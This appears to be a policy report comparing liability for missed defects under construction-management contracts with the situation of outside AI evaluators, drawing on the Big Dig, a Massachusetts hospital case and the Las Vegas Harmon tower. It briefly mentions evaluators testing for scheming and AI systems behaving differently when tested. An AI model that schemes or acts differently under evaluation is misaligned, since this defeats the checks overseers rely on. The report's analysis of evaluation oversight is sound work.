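# Agency and At-Risk Construction Management as Models for Independent AI Evaluators: Who Pays for Missed Defects

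## Who carries the risk under the two kinds of construction manager

In construction management, an owner hires a specialist firm to help plan, price and supervise a building project. There are two kinds of construction manager. An agency construction manager ("agency manager") advises the owner for a fee, holds no contracts with the firms that do the building, and does not guarantee the price. A construction manager at risk ("manager at risk") also advises during design, but then takes on those contracts and guarantees a maximum price.

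Among other duties, both kinds of construction manager check drawings, estimates and finished work for the owner, and sometimes they miss a fault. Who pays for a missed fault depends on which kind of manager the owner hired, but less than the names suggest. The same question now arises for the outside organisations that test frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. These evaluators often depend on the developers they assess for money or access, and nobody has settled what they should lose, if anything, when they miss something. Building owners have faced many versions of this problem, and the standard construction contracts contain their answers.

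### Who signs with whom

Most projects involve four parties. The owner commissions and pays for the building. The designer, usually an architect with engineers, draws and specifies it. Trade contractors pour the concrete, put up the steel and run the wiring. The construction manager coordinates everyone else.

The American Institute of Architects (AIA) publishes standard contract forms for both arrangements. Under AIA's *Standard Form of Agreement Between Owner and Construction Manager as Adviser* (2019), each trade contractor signs a contract with the owner. The agency manager helps choose the contractors, certifies what the owner owes them each month and keeps someone on site whenever work is being done, but is not a party to their contracts. AIA Contract Documents' *Summary* of the form describes the manager as separate and independent from both the architect and the contractor.

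The owner signs fewer contracts under the at-risk arrangement. AIA's *A primer on project delivery terms*, written with a contractors' association, lists two, one with the architect and one with the manager. The manager then hires the trade contractors as its own subcontractors. The architect and the manager have no contract with each other. In both arrangements the owner hires the architect, which matters a good deal when something goes wrong.

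The manager at risk earns a fee, which may be a lump sum or a percentage of the cost. Under AIA's *Standard Form of Agreement Between Owner and Construction Manager as Constructor* (2019), the owner reimburses the cost of the work and pays the fee, up to a guaranteed maximum price. This maximum is the sum of the estimated cost, the fee and a contingency, which is a reserve that only the manager may use, for costs that the price covers but no other line item does. The manager pays anything above the maximum. The maximum is based on a list of drawings and written assumptions, so a change order raises it if the owner later wants a larger building or better materials.

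The two kinds of manager make different promises about defects. The agency manager promises to meet a standard of care, which means working with the skill and care that construction managers in the same locality ordinarily show. If it does so, it owes nothing for a bad outcome. The manager at risk gives a warranty, which is a promise about the result. Under the general conditions that apply to it during construction (AIA, 2017), it warrants that the work will match the contract documents and be free from defects, except those inherent in the quality that the documents call for. An owner has to prove the defect in either case, but has to prove carelessness only when suing on the standard of care.

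Two financial products back these promises. Professional liability insurance pays for negligent acts, errors and omissions in professional services, and the AIA adviser form requires the agency manager to carry it. Under a performance bond, a third company, the surety, guarantees that it will finish the job or pay the owner up to a stated sum if the builder defaults.

A latent defect is a fault that a reasonable inspection at handover does not reveal and that appears later. The opposite is a patent defect. Cohen Seglias, a construction law firm, cites a 1973 decision in which a US contract appeals board called a defect patent because the government could have found it "without undue effort". A defect the buyer knew about at acceptance is also patent, however well hidden it was.

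### An $8 million overrun and an $8 million defect

Suppose a project has a guaranteed price of $100 million and ends up costing $108 million with no change of scope. Suppose also, as a separate misfortune, that a hidden defect appears three years after handover and costs $8 million to put right. The cause could be bad workmanship or bad design. The owner's first recourse in each case looks like this:

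| Event | With an agency manager | With a manager at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun, same scope | Owner pays, except for losses that fixed-price trade contractors absorb | Manager pays |
| Latent defect from bad workmanship | Owner claims from the trade contractor that did the work | Owner claims from the manager, who then pursues the subcontractor |
| Latent defect from bad design | Owner bears it and may sue the architect | Owner bears it and may sue the architect |

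The $100 million might consist of $92 million in estimated cost, $4 million in contingency and a $4 million fee. If an overrun brings cost and fee together to $108 million, the manager at risk has spent $104 million and collects $100 million. The manager has used up the contingency, earned no fee and lost $4 million.

With an agency manager there is no such ceiling, and the $100 million is only a budget. Under the AIA adviser form, the manager's estimates represent its judgment, and it expressly does not warrant that bids will match them. Trade contractors may still bear some of the overrun. According to AIA Contract Documents' *Instructions* for the matching trade contract, the owner can hire each contractor for a fixed sum, or for cost with or without a maximum, and a contractor who underbid a fixed-sum job absorbs the loss. But the owner pays if bids come in high or if work falls into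 a gap between two contracts. To recover any of that money from the manager, the owner would have to show that a competent manager would not have produced that estimate.

The example is simpler than real projects because it assumes "no change of scope". Payne's *Construction Management at-Risk*, written from his position as head of a construction consultancy, traces many disputes to owners treating the price as firm when managers mean it to be conditional, since it is based on incomplete drawings. The two sides then argue over what was "reasonably inferable" from those drawings. FDOT's *CM@Risk* shows that Florida's transport department has the manager submit its price when the contract documents are about half complete, which leaves much to dispute. On a real project, the owner might well end up paying part of the $8 million overrun.

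Now the defect. Imagine that a crew installed the waterproofing behind the cladding badly, and that in the third year the walls begin to rot. Owners and builders alike often believe that the builder's responsibility ends after twelve months. Miller Nash's *Warranty vs. Correction Period*, a law firm's guide to the AIA wording, explains why it does not. For one year after completion the builder must come back and fix faulty work. After that year the duty to return lapses but the warranty survives, and the owner can sue on it for money until the legal deadline for lawsuits passes. (An owner who finds a fault during the first year and gives the builder no chance to fix it loses both rights.)

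The owner claims $8 million from the manager at risk. The manager cannot defend itself by saying that a subcontractor did the work, because under the AIA general conditions it is responsible for its subcontractors' acts and omissions. It also cannot rely on the fact that the architect or a testing laboratory inspected the wall and passed it. The manager pays and tries to recover the money from the waterproofing subcontractor, but if that firm has closed, the manager absorbs the loss. If the manager has become insolvent, the owner may turn to the surety, although a bond can set its own deadline for claims and three years may be too late.

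The rule for rework during construction is more lenient toward the manager. Under AIA's at-risk form, *A133™* (2019), the cost of correcting a subcontractor's faulty work is reimbursable, provided that the manager was not negligent and cannot recover the money elsewhere. The owner can therefore end up paying to fix bad work if there is room left under the price ceiling. In the example there is no room left, so the manager pays.

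With an agency manager, the owner first claims against the waterproofing contractor, whose contract is with the owner and will normally contain a warranty. If that contractor is insolvent, the owner has lost its main source of payment and will turn to the manager, but that claim has poor prospects. The AIA adviser form makes the manager responsible for its own negligence but not for a contractor's failure to build to the documents. The manager has to determine only "in general" that work conforms, and when it certifies a payment it does not represent that it made exhaustive or continuous inspections. The manager also promised roughly a reasonable inspection, which by definition would not have revealed a latent defect. The owner's best argument is that the fault, though invisible at handover, was visible earlier, when the wall stood open for some weeks with the manager's representative on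 site.

If the crew instead installed the waterproofing exactly as the architect drew it, but the drawing was wrong, the manager at risk has delivered what it promised, since it warrants that the work will conform to the documents. Under the AIA general conditions, the manager must study the drawings to coordinate the job, as a contractor rather than a licensed designer, and report any errors it finds. It is liable for errors in the documents only if it neglects either duty, in which case it owes the costs that a proper reading and report would have avoided. If the manager met both duties, the owner bears the $8 million and can sue the architect for falling short of the architect's standard of care. An agency manager leaves the owner in much the same position. It also reviews the drawings, and it may rely on the architect's work unless it becomes aware of a mistake.

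A manager at risk may bear some responsibility for design errors because it spends months reviewing the design before naming a price. Payne warns that courts have occasionally read that involvement as a duty to detect such errors, but notes that the case law is thin. A Massachusetts ruling about a hospital left responsibility for the design with the owner but reduced it because of the manager's involvement.

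### What the words "at risk" cover

Judging from the worked example, a manager at risk makes separate promises about the price, the quality of construction, and often the schedule, all in one contract. Together these seem to cover less than the whole building, though the label may lead an owner to think the manager is responsible for all of it.

The AIA primer warns that people use "at risk" in two senses. It can mean that the manager holds the trade contracts and so takes the risk of their performance, or that the manager has guaranteed a price. The primer uses the first sense and treats a guaranteed price as typical but not essential. Everyday summaries tend to focus on the price. FDOT describes the risk as that of meeting the guaranteed price, and the Kentucky Legislature's *Construction Management at Risk* lists cost control, savings and optional schedule guarantees among the method's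 advantages. Neither covers who pays for defective work.

The manager's warranty and its signature on the waterproofing subcontract helped the owner in the third year, but the price guarantee did not. A manager could sign the subcontract and give a warranty without guaranteeing a price, and would owe the same $8 million. If the manager had guaranteed only the price and taken no responsibility for the work, the owner would have had to pursue the subcontractor. A price guarantee might even make defects more likely, since Payne lists among the owner's worries that a manager will cut quality to stay within budget.

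The parties also settle schedule risk separately. The AIA at-risk form has a blank for liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance that the manager owes for finishing late, which the parties can leave empty. If they fill it in, AIA Contract Documents' *Instructions* for the form require the figure to bear a reasonable relation to the owner's actual loss from delay and not to serve as a penalty.

### From adviser to seller

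A manager at risk begins as an adviser during design, when it owes reasonable care but guarantees none of its estimates. This is close to the position of an agency manager, and FDOT calls it the "owner's agent" at this stage. The manager then proposes a price, which the owner may accept, reject or negotiate. It becomes at risk when the owner accepts, because it then has a duty to complete the building at or below that price.

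The at-risk manager spends months advising the owner on what the building should cost, then sells the owner a building that its advice helped shape. A high estimate and a large contingency would protect it from loss, and may increase its profit if the contract lets it share in savings. The AIA at-risk form partly addresses this conflict by keeping a "relationship of trust and confidence" between the two, and by having both the owner and the architect review the price, but these clauses seem unlikely to remove it. The agency manager never becomes a seller, and under the adviser form it may not take on any interest that would reasonably appear to compromise its judgment unless the owner knows and consents. Its weakness is that it stands to lose little by being wrong.

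### What an AI evaluator does

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's AI systems or reviews the developer's claims about their safety. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the process that evaluators fit into. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as being able to give substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

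An outside evaluator can enter at either stage. It may rerun the developer's tests or ask whether they measure the right thing. For example, a quiz about pathogens might show an ability to make weapons or only a good grasp of microbiology. Some evaluators bring their own methods. METR, a research organisation, has task suites that measure how well models carry out AI research on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Others attack the safeguards as a malicious user would, or lend expertise the developer lacks. Evaluators need documents, access to the model and sometimes a version with less safety training, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. They deliver findings and recommendations, and the developer decides what to do with them.

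For an AI evaluator, a missed defect is a dangerous capability, behaviour or safeguard failure that the check should have found. AI systems have latent defects too. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many different adversaries try the system.

The comparison with building is this report's own, not the forum's. The evaluator seems to resemble an agency manager because it advises, does not build, and guarantees nothing. The developer resembles the owner because it brings in the checker and decides whether to go ahead. But the developer also designs and builds the system, so it has no separate architect or contractor to bring claims against. The public, which may suffer most from a missed hazard, has no contract with either party. The owner of the rotting wall hired the checker and also bore the loss, so it had a strong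 reason to want the fault found. An AI developer may bear only part of the loss. One could instead treat the public as the owner and the developer as the builder, but then the builder has chosen its own inspector.

The guaranteed price has no obvious counterpart in AI evaluation. Nobody needs an evaluator to cap the cost of training a model, and an evaluator that lost money whenever a release ran late would have a reason to hurry. A closer analogy is the warranty, a financially backed promise that a system lacks a stated dangerous capability or that a safeguard works. *Emerging Legal Risks for Construction Management Professionals* (2006) finds that either kind of construction manager can owe duties to people outside the contract, on the basis of superior knowledge or superior control. An evaluator may well have superior knowledge, but it seldom has control, because the developer decides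 how much the evaluator sees and whether to act on its findings.

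## Boston's Big Dig: an adviser with no price risk and a fatal defect

Boston's Central Artery/Tunnel project, known as the Big Dig, put an elevated highway underground and extended another highway to the airport. The state planned to finish it in 1998 for $2.6 billion but completed the main construction in 2006 for more than $14 billion. No state agency had the staff or expertise to run a project that large, so in 1985 Massachusetts hired a joint venture of two engineering firms, Bechtel and Parsons Brinckerhoff ("the consultant"), and kept it on for about twenty years through a series of limited-term contracts. In July 2006, part of a tunnel ceiling fell on a car and killed a passenger. The fullest account of the cause is *Ceiling Collapse in the Interstate 90 Connector Tunnel* (2007), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency.

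### An agency manager that also designed

The consultant was mostly an agency manager. A state agency signed the design and construction contracts, while the consultant reviewed designs, posted engineers on site, monitored the contractors' quality control and tracked costs. The consultant did not guarantee a price. The state reimbursed its labour and expenses and also paid it a fixed fee.

The consultant put that fee at $122 million for 1985 to 2005, out of total payments of about $2 billion. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Analysis of Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff's Reply to The Boston Globe's Investigative News Series* (2003) quoted the figure and added that the consultant also received $110 in overhead for every $100 of direct costs. The office complained that delays and contract changes raised the consultant's pay. The consultant answered that its terms were normal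 for the industry and that it had always had incentives to limit delays, overruns or both.

The consultant departed from pure agency management by also doing design work. It prepared the concept studies and preliminary designs, about a quarter of the design effort. Other firms turned these into final drawings, which the consultant then reviewed, and in some cases it did the final design itself. When a contractor found a design error on site, the consultant might therefore be investigating its own mistake. The Inspector General compared the consultant's part in recovering the cost of such errors to "the fox guarding the hen house". From 1997 the owner, the Massachusetts Turnpike Authority, merged its project staff with the consultant's. The Authority's director of construction, who had represented the Authority in contract talks with the consultant, reported partly to the consultant's top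 manager. The owner knew about all of this and agreed to it, which is roughly what the AIA adviser form would have required.

### A two-minute test for a permanent load

The ceiling was made of concrete panels hung below the roof of the Interstate 90 tunnel. After an earlier tunnel proved expensive, officials and the consultant had chosen cheaper, heavier panels, for an estimated saving of $65 million across the project. Along most of the tunnel, builders had cast steel channels into the roof to hold the hangers. One stretch, the D Street portal, had already been built without them, so crews had to drill into the concrete and fix threaded steel rods in the holes.

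Gannett Fleming, which designed this section of the tunnel, wanted undercut anchors, which lock mechanically into a widened hole. In January 1997 the consultant told the firm not to use them because another contractor had had trouble installing them. Gannett Fleming presented research supporting the anchors in August, but the consultant did not change its mind, which left rods glued in with epoxy. The problem was the particular epoxy used, and the NTSB did not fault the decision to use glue.

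The epoxy came in two versions, Standard Set and Fast Set. Both were strong under a brief pull, but Fast Set was prone to creep, a slow, continuing deformation under a steady load. The supplier, Powers Fasteners, had evidence of this because Fast Set had failed creep tests in 1995 and 1996, and some anchors had pulled out in under two days in warm conditions. Yet its design manual indicated no difference in how long the two versions would hold. The contractor, Modern Continental, received Fast Set, apparently without knowing it had a choice.

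The one clear written warning came in December 1999, when the contractor submitted a draft technical report that restricted Fast Set to short-term loads such as wind and earthquakes. Two months later, with the ceiling already up, Gannett Fleming and the consultant, as second reviewer, approved the anchors without establishing which version of the epoxy the crews had used.

Gannett Fleming had calculated that each anchor would carry at most 2,600 pounds. A testing firm, which the contractor hired and the state approved, was to pull on every anchor with 3,250 pounds for two minutes. Site records show 38 failures in 548 tests, and crews replaced the anchors that failed. After the collapse, federal researchers pulled 188 anchors out of the roof, which took about 12,000 pounds on average, more than four times the design load. They also hung steady weights from nine anchors that had shown no sign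 of movement. One came out after 84 hours under 2,000 pounds, and another after seven hours under 3,000.

An anchor could therefore pass the test easily and still be unable to hold up the ceiling. Pulling harder would not have helped, because a two-minute test of strength could not reveal a failure that took weeks or years. The epoxy behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it, but evaluators cannot assume that an AI system will do the same.

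### Loose anchors in 1999 and 2001

The first sign came in September 1999, when a worker installing ductwork above the ceiling noticed that at least one hanger plate had moved about a sixteenth of an inch away from the roof. By early October the largest gap was about half an inch, in a section only two months old. The contractor told the consultant, which suspected poor workmanship, such as dirty holes, uneven loading or overtightened nuts. There was some evidence for this, because when testers pulled on the worst anchor again, it slid out with concrete dust on the epoxy and patches that had not mixed properly. Powers sent people to look, then wrote that problems with adhesive anchors typically appear at once rather than over time.

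Some of the consultant's own engineers were unhappy with the proposed repair. Its design manager wrote that the key missing information was the cause of the failure, and its structural engineer called the lack of an explanation glaring. The consultant rejected the contractor's plan and asked what type of epoxy Powers was supplying. The two sides then corresponded about how hard to pull on the anchors in the next tests and who would pay for them. In February 2000 they agreed to replace the failed anchors, using the same epoxy, and to retest the others in that area at 6,350 pounds. Of 187 anchors, 19 failed. The file closed in January 2001 with the cause still unknown.

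That December an inspector found anchors pulling away in another part of the tunnel. These had already passed the 6,350-pound test, which gave good reason to doubt the tougher test as well. The consultant ordered new anchors and another test. Its field engineers noted further slippage in 2001 and 2002, and the NTSB found no record of any response.

The NTSB thought that engineers and builders in general knew little about creep in adhesive anchors. Under the usual standard of care, the consultant could fairly use that to defend having approved the epoxy. It is a much weaker defence for having stopped watching the anchors, which the consultant could have done without understanding why the epoxy was failing. The consultant had seen anchors coming out of the roof, and had written about it, more than three years before the tunnel opened. The owner of the rotting wall, by contrast, could argue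 only that the agency manager might have seen the fault in time.

The owner also missed a chance to find the defect. The tunnel opened in January 2003, and that November the consultant produced an inspection manual that covered the ceiling hangers. The Turnpike Authority did not use it. Officials later said they had needed to build a database, finish reviewing the manual and train staff. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone inspected the ceiling between the opening and the collapse, although a quick look above the panels would have shown the danger.

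On the night of 10 July 2006, all 20 anchors in one row came out. About 26 tons of concrete and steel fell, killing Milena Del Valle and slightly injuring her husband, who was driving. The owner never replaced the ceiling there because the ventilation system did not need it so close to the tunnel mouth.

### Who paid, and for what

In January 2008 the consultant agreed to pay the federal and state governments just over $407 million, including interest. Another $51 million came on behalf of 24 design firms, but the firms themselves paid only $11.1 million of it, according to Insurance Journal (2008). The other $40 million came from an insurance programme that the owner controlled. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Total Big Dig Recoveries to Date* brings the count up to December 2008. With the January settlement divided between the consultant and the designers, it looks like this:

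| Payer | Amount ($ million) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 407.1 | Ceiling, defective tunnel walls, overbilling, concrete |
| 24 design firms and insurance programme | 51.1 | Design errors |
| AIG, an insurer | 58.5 | Overcharges for workers' compensation insurance |
| Aggregate Industries | 50.0 | Substandard concrete |
| Modern Continental | 21.0 | Damages |
| Powers Fasteners | 16.0 | Ceiling |
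| Total | 603.7 | |

The total is about 4 percent of the project's $14.79 billion cost, and the AIG money had nothing to do with defects.

The $407 million covered more than the missed anchors. *Big Dig Management Consultant and Designers to Pay $450 Million* (2008), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, lists four areas in which the consultant admitted failures, including the ceiling. The investigation had begun with a 2004 breach in the wall of a different tunnel. The Department of Justice divided the money by purpose, not by defect, with over $40 million to settle false claims under state law and over $335 million for future repairs.

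The sums that plainly concern the ceiling are much smaller. Powers paid its $16 million and agreed to recall the epoxy. WBUR's *Mass. Settles Over Big Dig Collapse* (2009) also reports about $1.7 million from Gannett Fleming, including payments it gave up, and $200,000 from Sika, which made the epoxy. Public bodies therefore received about $18 million. Powers also paid the Del Valle family $6 million. A later news story, *State says some light fixtures in Big Dig tunnels are flawed* (2011), puts the family's 2008 settlement with the Authority, the consultant and other contractors at about $28 million.

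The amount each company paid did not closely match how much it knew about the epoxy. Powers knew the most, but CBS News describes it as a family-owned firm with 240 employees, and its lawyer said a settlement like the consultant's was "out of Powers' price range". Powers was probably judgment-proof for a claim of that size, meaning it had too few assets or too little insurance to pay it.

### Ten more years of liability

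The 2008 agreement also covered defects that nobody had found yet. Under the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Big Dig $458.2 Million Global Agreement*, the two governments could bring claims against Bechtel and Parsons Brinckerhoff if a future catastrophe connected with the project caused more than $50 million in damage. Until October 2017, the firms gave up the right to argue that such a claim came too late. In return, damages could not exceed $100 million per event, and claims would go to binding arbitration.

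So a $40 million failure would fall outside the clause, and a $300 million one would leave the public to pay at least $200 million. An arbitrator would also still have to decide whether the consultant was to blame, so the clause was not a warranty. The governments did gain time, which matters a great deal with latent defects. In January 2002 the state had asked for a waiver covering all of the consultant's work, and the consultant had offered one only case by case. Slow faults kept appearing, and by 2011 state officials were dealing with corroded light fixtures in the tunnels, though the clause would have applied only if the damage had passed the threshold.

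### What the consultant stood to lose beforehand

An adviser with no price risk thus ended up paying roughly three times its fee. But the consultant's incentive to be careful in 1999 depended on what it expected to lose then, which was probably little. The eventual payment therefore doesn't show that such an adviser already has enough reason to be careful.

Insurance Journal's *Liability contracts could complicate Big Dig recovery efforts* (2006) reports that, while crews were gluing in the anchors, the contract limited the state's recovery to insurance plus 150 percent of the consultant's fee. From 2001 the limit was insurance plus $100 million, or about $150 million in all. The consultant owed nothing for lost tolls or for the loss of use of a closed road. The limits did not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, fraud or active concealment, so a very large claim was possible but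 would have seemed unlikely, especially given the state's record of collecting money. In six years its cost recovery programme had brought in $30,000 from about $83.5 million of disputed changes, and the Inspector General found no action against the consultant.

The consultant came under more pressure later, some of it before anyone died. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Inspector General's Investigation Leads to $146 million Big Dig Lawsuit* records that the Turnpike Authority sued in March 2004, alleging that the consultant had hidden the project's true cost. The death then added the threat of prosecution. According to the Sun Journal, the state attorney general said in 2008 that prosecutors believed they could have charged the consultant but chose to negotiate.

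The maximum fine for corporate manslaughter in Massachusetts was $1,000, so the consultant had far more to fear from a ban on public contracts, which the state promised in the settlement not to seek. Few private owners could have applied that kind of pressure. The consultant also admitted that documents certifying the tunnels' safety and substantial completion were inaccurate, which may have weakened its ability to rely on the contractual limits.

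There is little sign that the prospect of paying made the consultant more careful at the time. In December 1999, when the firm seemed to have little money at stake, some of its engineers pressed for an explanation, but the firm went ahead without one. A larger expected loss might have persuaded it to monitor for a few months, which would have been cheap. Still, others with a more direct stake did no better. Modern Continental was responsible for the quality of its own work and also stopped checking. The Turnpike Authority owned the tunnel and would bear any loss it could not recover, yet it left the inspection manual unused for more than two and a half years.

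A guaranteed price would probably have made matters worse, because reopening a finished ceiling takes time and money. A warranty on the work might have helped, but only if the consultant had believed the ceiling could fall.

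## What a manager at risk guarantees: a Massachusetts hospital and a Las Vegas tower

Unlike the Big Dig consultant, who guaranteed neither, a manager at risk usually guarantees both the price and the work. Two lawsuits give some idea of what those guarantees are worth when something goes wrong. In Massachusetts, a state agency and its manager at risk disagreed about who should pay for mistakes in a hospital's drawings. In Las Vegas, a builder put up a tower with badly placed steel, and the owner tore it down before it opened.

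### Five feet of equipment in a two-foot gap

The hospital was a state psychiatric facility in Worcester. Its owner, the state's Division of Capital Asset Management and Maintenance (DCAM), hired Ellenzweig Associates to design it. When the design was partly complete, DCAM hired Gilbane Building Company as manager at risk. Rubinstein and McBrady (2014), in *Superior Court holds construction manager at-risk responsible for design errors*, put the guaranteed maximum price at $237 million. Gilbane then hired Coghlin Electrical Contractors to do the wiring.

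Coghlin kept roughly to schedule for its first year on site. It later claimed that errors and changes from about November 2010 had raised its labour hours by 49 percent. The clearest example was the ceilings, where the drawings left two feet below the steel but the design called for about five feet of mechanical and electrical work. After six weeks of trying to resolve the problem, Coghlin was told to put its wiring as high as possible and leave the rest for later. It also complained that the designer had specified certain electrical fixtures and then rejected them, and that Gilbane had managed the job badly, for instance by failing to issue monthly schedules.

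Coghlin's contract was with Gilbane, so in 2013 it sued Gilbane. Gilbane answered that the state should pay for any design errors, and it brought DCAM into the case. Gilbane could not sue the designer, Ellenzweig, because the two had no contract. Ellenzweig could therefore end up paying for a bad drawing only if Gilbane could first pass the cost to DCAM, and DCAM argued that Gilbane could not.

### The owner's promise about the drawings

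Gilbane relied on the implied warranty of design. Under this rule, an owner who gives a builder plans to follow promises that they are good enough for the job, even if the contract doesn't say so. The US Supreme Court applied the rule in 1918, in *United States v. Spearin*, and Massachusetts courts follow it too. The builder has to show only that the plans had a defect and that the defect cost it money, not that the architect was careless. The owner does have to show carelessness when it sues the architect, so the owner can end up paying for a mistake that a competent architect might have made.

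Despite the warranty, a builder who comes across an obvious gap in the plans has to ask about it. The owner bears the cost of a subtle gap that a conscientious builder might miss. General clauses requiring the builder to check the plans and visit the site do not cancel the warranty.

Massachusetts courts had applied the rule to design-bid-build, the traditional method, in which the owner completes the design before inviting bids and the builder has no say in it. The trial judge in the Coghlin case decided that the rule did not protect managers at risk, because they accept "material changes in the roles and responsibilities". Gilbane had also agreed to indemnify DCAM, or cover its losses, for claims arising from the work. The judge thought this would oblige Gilbane to repay anything it won from DCAM, and he dismissed its claim against the state.

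That ruling would have made a manager at risk almost an insurer of the design. One argument for such a rule is that a manager that pays for every design error has a strong reason to look for errors before it names a price, and can raise that price to cover those it expects to miss.

The state's highest court nevertheless reversed the decision in 2015. In *Coghlin Electrical Contractors, Inc. vs. Gilbane Building Company*, Chief Justice Gants (2015) accepted that a manager at risk may influence the design and can allow for risk when negotiating the price. But he gave more weight to the owner's control of the design. A manager can recommend changes, which the owner is free to ignore, and the owner and its designer make the final decisions.

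Gants also pointed out that state law lets the parties agree on the maximum price when the design documents are only 60 percent complete. The manager may not have seen the other 40 percent, so it could hardly have priced the errors in it. The law also requires designers to carry as much liability insurance on at-risk projects as on others, which suggests that legislators had not meant to move the whole design risk to the manager. Gants read the indemnity as covering Gilbane's own performance, not the designer's.

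### Reasonable reliance

Gilbane got the warranty back in a weaker form. A traditional builder need only have relied on the plans in good faith, but a manager at risk must also prove that it acted reasonably in light of its own design duties. This is harder to prove the more design responsibility its contract gives it. It may recover only the losses that its reasonable reliance caused.

Gilbane's contract required it to compare the drawings with conditions on site, review them continually with a group of architects or engineers, and check that the different trades' work would fit together. But the contract also stated that Gilbane was not "assuming the Designer's responsibility for design".

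The court sent the case back without deciding who should pay for what, and Coghlin had not yet proved its allegations. To illustrate how the test might divide the cost, suppose Coghlin proved $1 million in extra labour, of which $600,000 came from the ceilings and $400,000 from the rejected fixtures. A coordination review should catch a ceiling too shallow for its contents, so Gilbane would struggle to show that it had reasonably relied on those drawings and might have to bear the $600,000. But Gilbane could hardly have foreseen that the designer would reject its own choice of fixtures, so DCAM would probably owe the $400,000. The AIA general conditions would lead to a similar result.

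The ruling suggests that when a checker also advises on fixes, the party in control should be responsible, except for whatever the checker contributed and should have caught. An AI developer that can accept or reject an evaluator's advice would remain responsible for its system. But an evaluator that had helped redesign a safeguard, perhaps while embedded inside the developer, could not excuse a later failure by saying it had trusted the developer's design, at least where its own review should have revealed the problem. The analogy is loose, because Gilbane was trying to recover money from the party that had hired it, and nobody had been injured.

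The rule could also discourage useful work. Because the manager's contractual duties affect how much it has to prove, a cautious manager might promise to review less. An evaluator under the same rule might prefer to hand over test results without suggesting how to improve the safeguards, even if it understood their weaknesses better than the developer did. Owners can also use the contract to reduce the manager's protection, since an express disclaimer would have removed Gilbane's warranty altogether.

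### What Perini had promised in Las Vegas

The Harmon tower was part of CityCenter, an $8.5 billion complex of hotels, flats and shops on the Las Vegas Strip. MGM Mirage, a casino company later renamed MGM Resorts, owned the complex in equal shares with Dubai World, a state-owned investment company. The Harmon was to have 49 storeys, with 400 hotel rooms and about 200 flats. According to the Nevada Supreme Court's opinion in *Halcrow, Inc. vs. The Eighth Judicial District Court* (Saitta, 2013), MGM hired an architect and a general contractor, Perini Building Company. The architect hired the structural engineer, Halcrow, and Perini hired the steel subcontractor.

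Perini held the trade contracts, so it resembled a manager at risk in one of the two senses that the AIA primer describes. It is uncertain whether it had also guaranteed the price. Perini Corporation's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2008, explains guaranteed maximum prices and says that its private building clients often used them, but this general description does not establish what Perini had agreed with MGM.

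If CityCenter did have a price ceiling, it rose a long way. The construction trade magazine ENR's *Perini Sues MGM Mirage Over CityCenter Hotel-Casino Project in Las Vegas* reports Perini's complaint that the contract had grown from $3.5 billion to $6.8 billion, which Perini blamed partly on design changes. MGM had also promised the project's lenders that it would cover overruns. According to CityCenter Holdings' *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2009, this guarantee had no upper limit, and by the end of 2012 MGM had paid in $692 million. MGM's guarantee does not rule out one from Perini, since a builder can guarantee a price to an owner who has given its own guarantee to a lender. But it does make the Harmon better evidence about a builder's responsibility for its subcontractors than about price ceilings.

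### Sixty-two false reports

The first faults found were in the link beams, short concrete beams that tie a tower's walls together and help it withstand earthquakes. The subcontractor Pacific Coast Steel had installed the reinforcing steel in these beams incorrectly on 15 of the 22 storeys then built. The Las Vegas Sun's *Harmon flaws haven't brought big fallout* reports that workers had in some cases sawn off protruding bars so that they would not show.

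Clark County requires owners to hire an approved private inspector for complicated structural work, and MGM had hired Converse Consultants. According to ENR's *Las Vegas High Rise Problem Snares California Inspector*, Converse issued 62 daily reports between March and July 2008 stating that the steel in the link beams between floors 6 and 20 was correct.

The Las Vegas Sun's *Company that missed CityCenter flaws might face suspension* (2009) reports that a county hearing officer concluded that two Converse inspectors had falsified the reports. He believed they had not inspected the steel thoroughly, and he rejected the possibility that they had made honest mistakes. One of them had told county officials that he had never read construction plans before the Harmon job. The hearing officer also blamed their superiors for poor training and supervision. Converse disputed many of his findings.

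The two inspectors had reported problems on some other levels of the tower, which may have made their clean reports more convincing.

The county was supposed to oversee private inspectors, but its own monitors did not report the problem either. GlobeSt, a property news site, says Perini also missed it. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *How did tower flaws persist* (2009), an employee of the structural engineer noticed the problem in July 2008 while walking round the site. By then crews had poured concrete over much of the steel. The county investigated and later ordered MGM to have an approved expert recheck Converse's other work at CityCenter.

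Halcrow had designed the structure, so its employee would have known how the steel should look. The firm also had a contractual duty to observe and inspect the work during construction. The steel subcontractors later tried to sue Halcrow, alleging that it had failed to make timely inspections. The Nevada Supreme Court blocked the claim, holding that a firm that has lost only money on a commercial project cannot sue a design professional for negligent misrepresentation and must rely on its contracts instead.

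### Demolition

In January 2009 the owners cancelled the flats and cut the tower to about half its planned height, partly because of the recession. Investigators then found defects in other parts of the structure, and work stopped for good. According to CityCenter Holdings' *Form 10-K* for 2012, an engineer hired by the owner found missing or misplaced steel in columns, beams and walls throughout the tower below the 21st floor. He wrote that an earthquake of the strength assumed in the building code would probably bring down part or all of the tower. The county demanded a plan to remove the danger, and the owner chose demolition. Perini disputed the danger and blamed MGM's designers for the project's failure.

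The owner had trouble proving how widespread the defects were. Its engineer had tested 27 percent of the most critical structural elements and projected his results onto the rest. In July 2012 the trial judge refused to let the jury hear the projection, partly because the engineer had not chosen the test sites at random. The owner had to plan another round of destructive testing, and the judge withdrew her permission to demolish the building. Demolition began in 2014. The engineer may well have been right about the whole tower, but a checker who wants to make claims about untested parts needs to choose a sample that can support those claims.

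### How both sides collected

In 2010, Perini sued CityCenter's owners for about $490 million that it said they had not paid for its work. It also registered a lien, a claim on the property as security for payment. The owners replied that Perini owed them money, partly for the defective tower. Meanwhile, they settled directly with 215 of Perini's subcontractors, and in August 2012 Perini reduced its lien to about $191 million.

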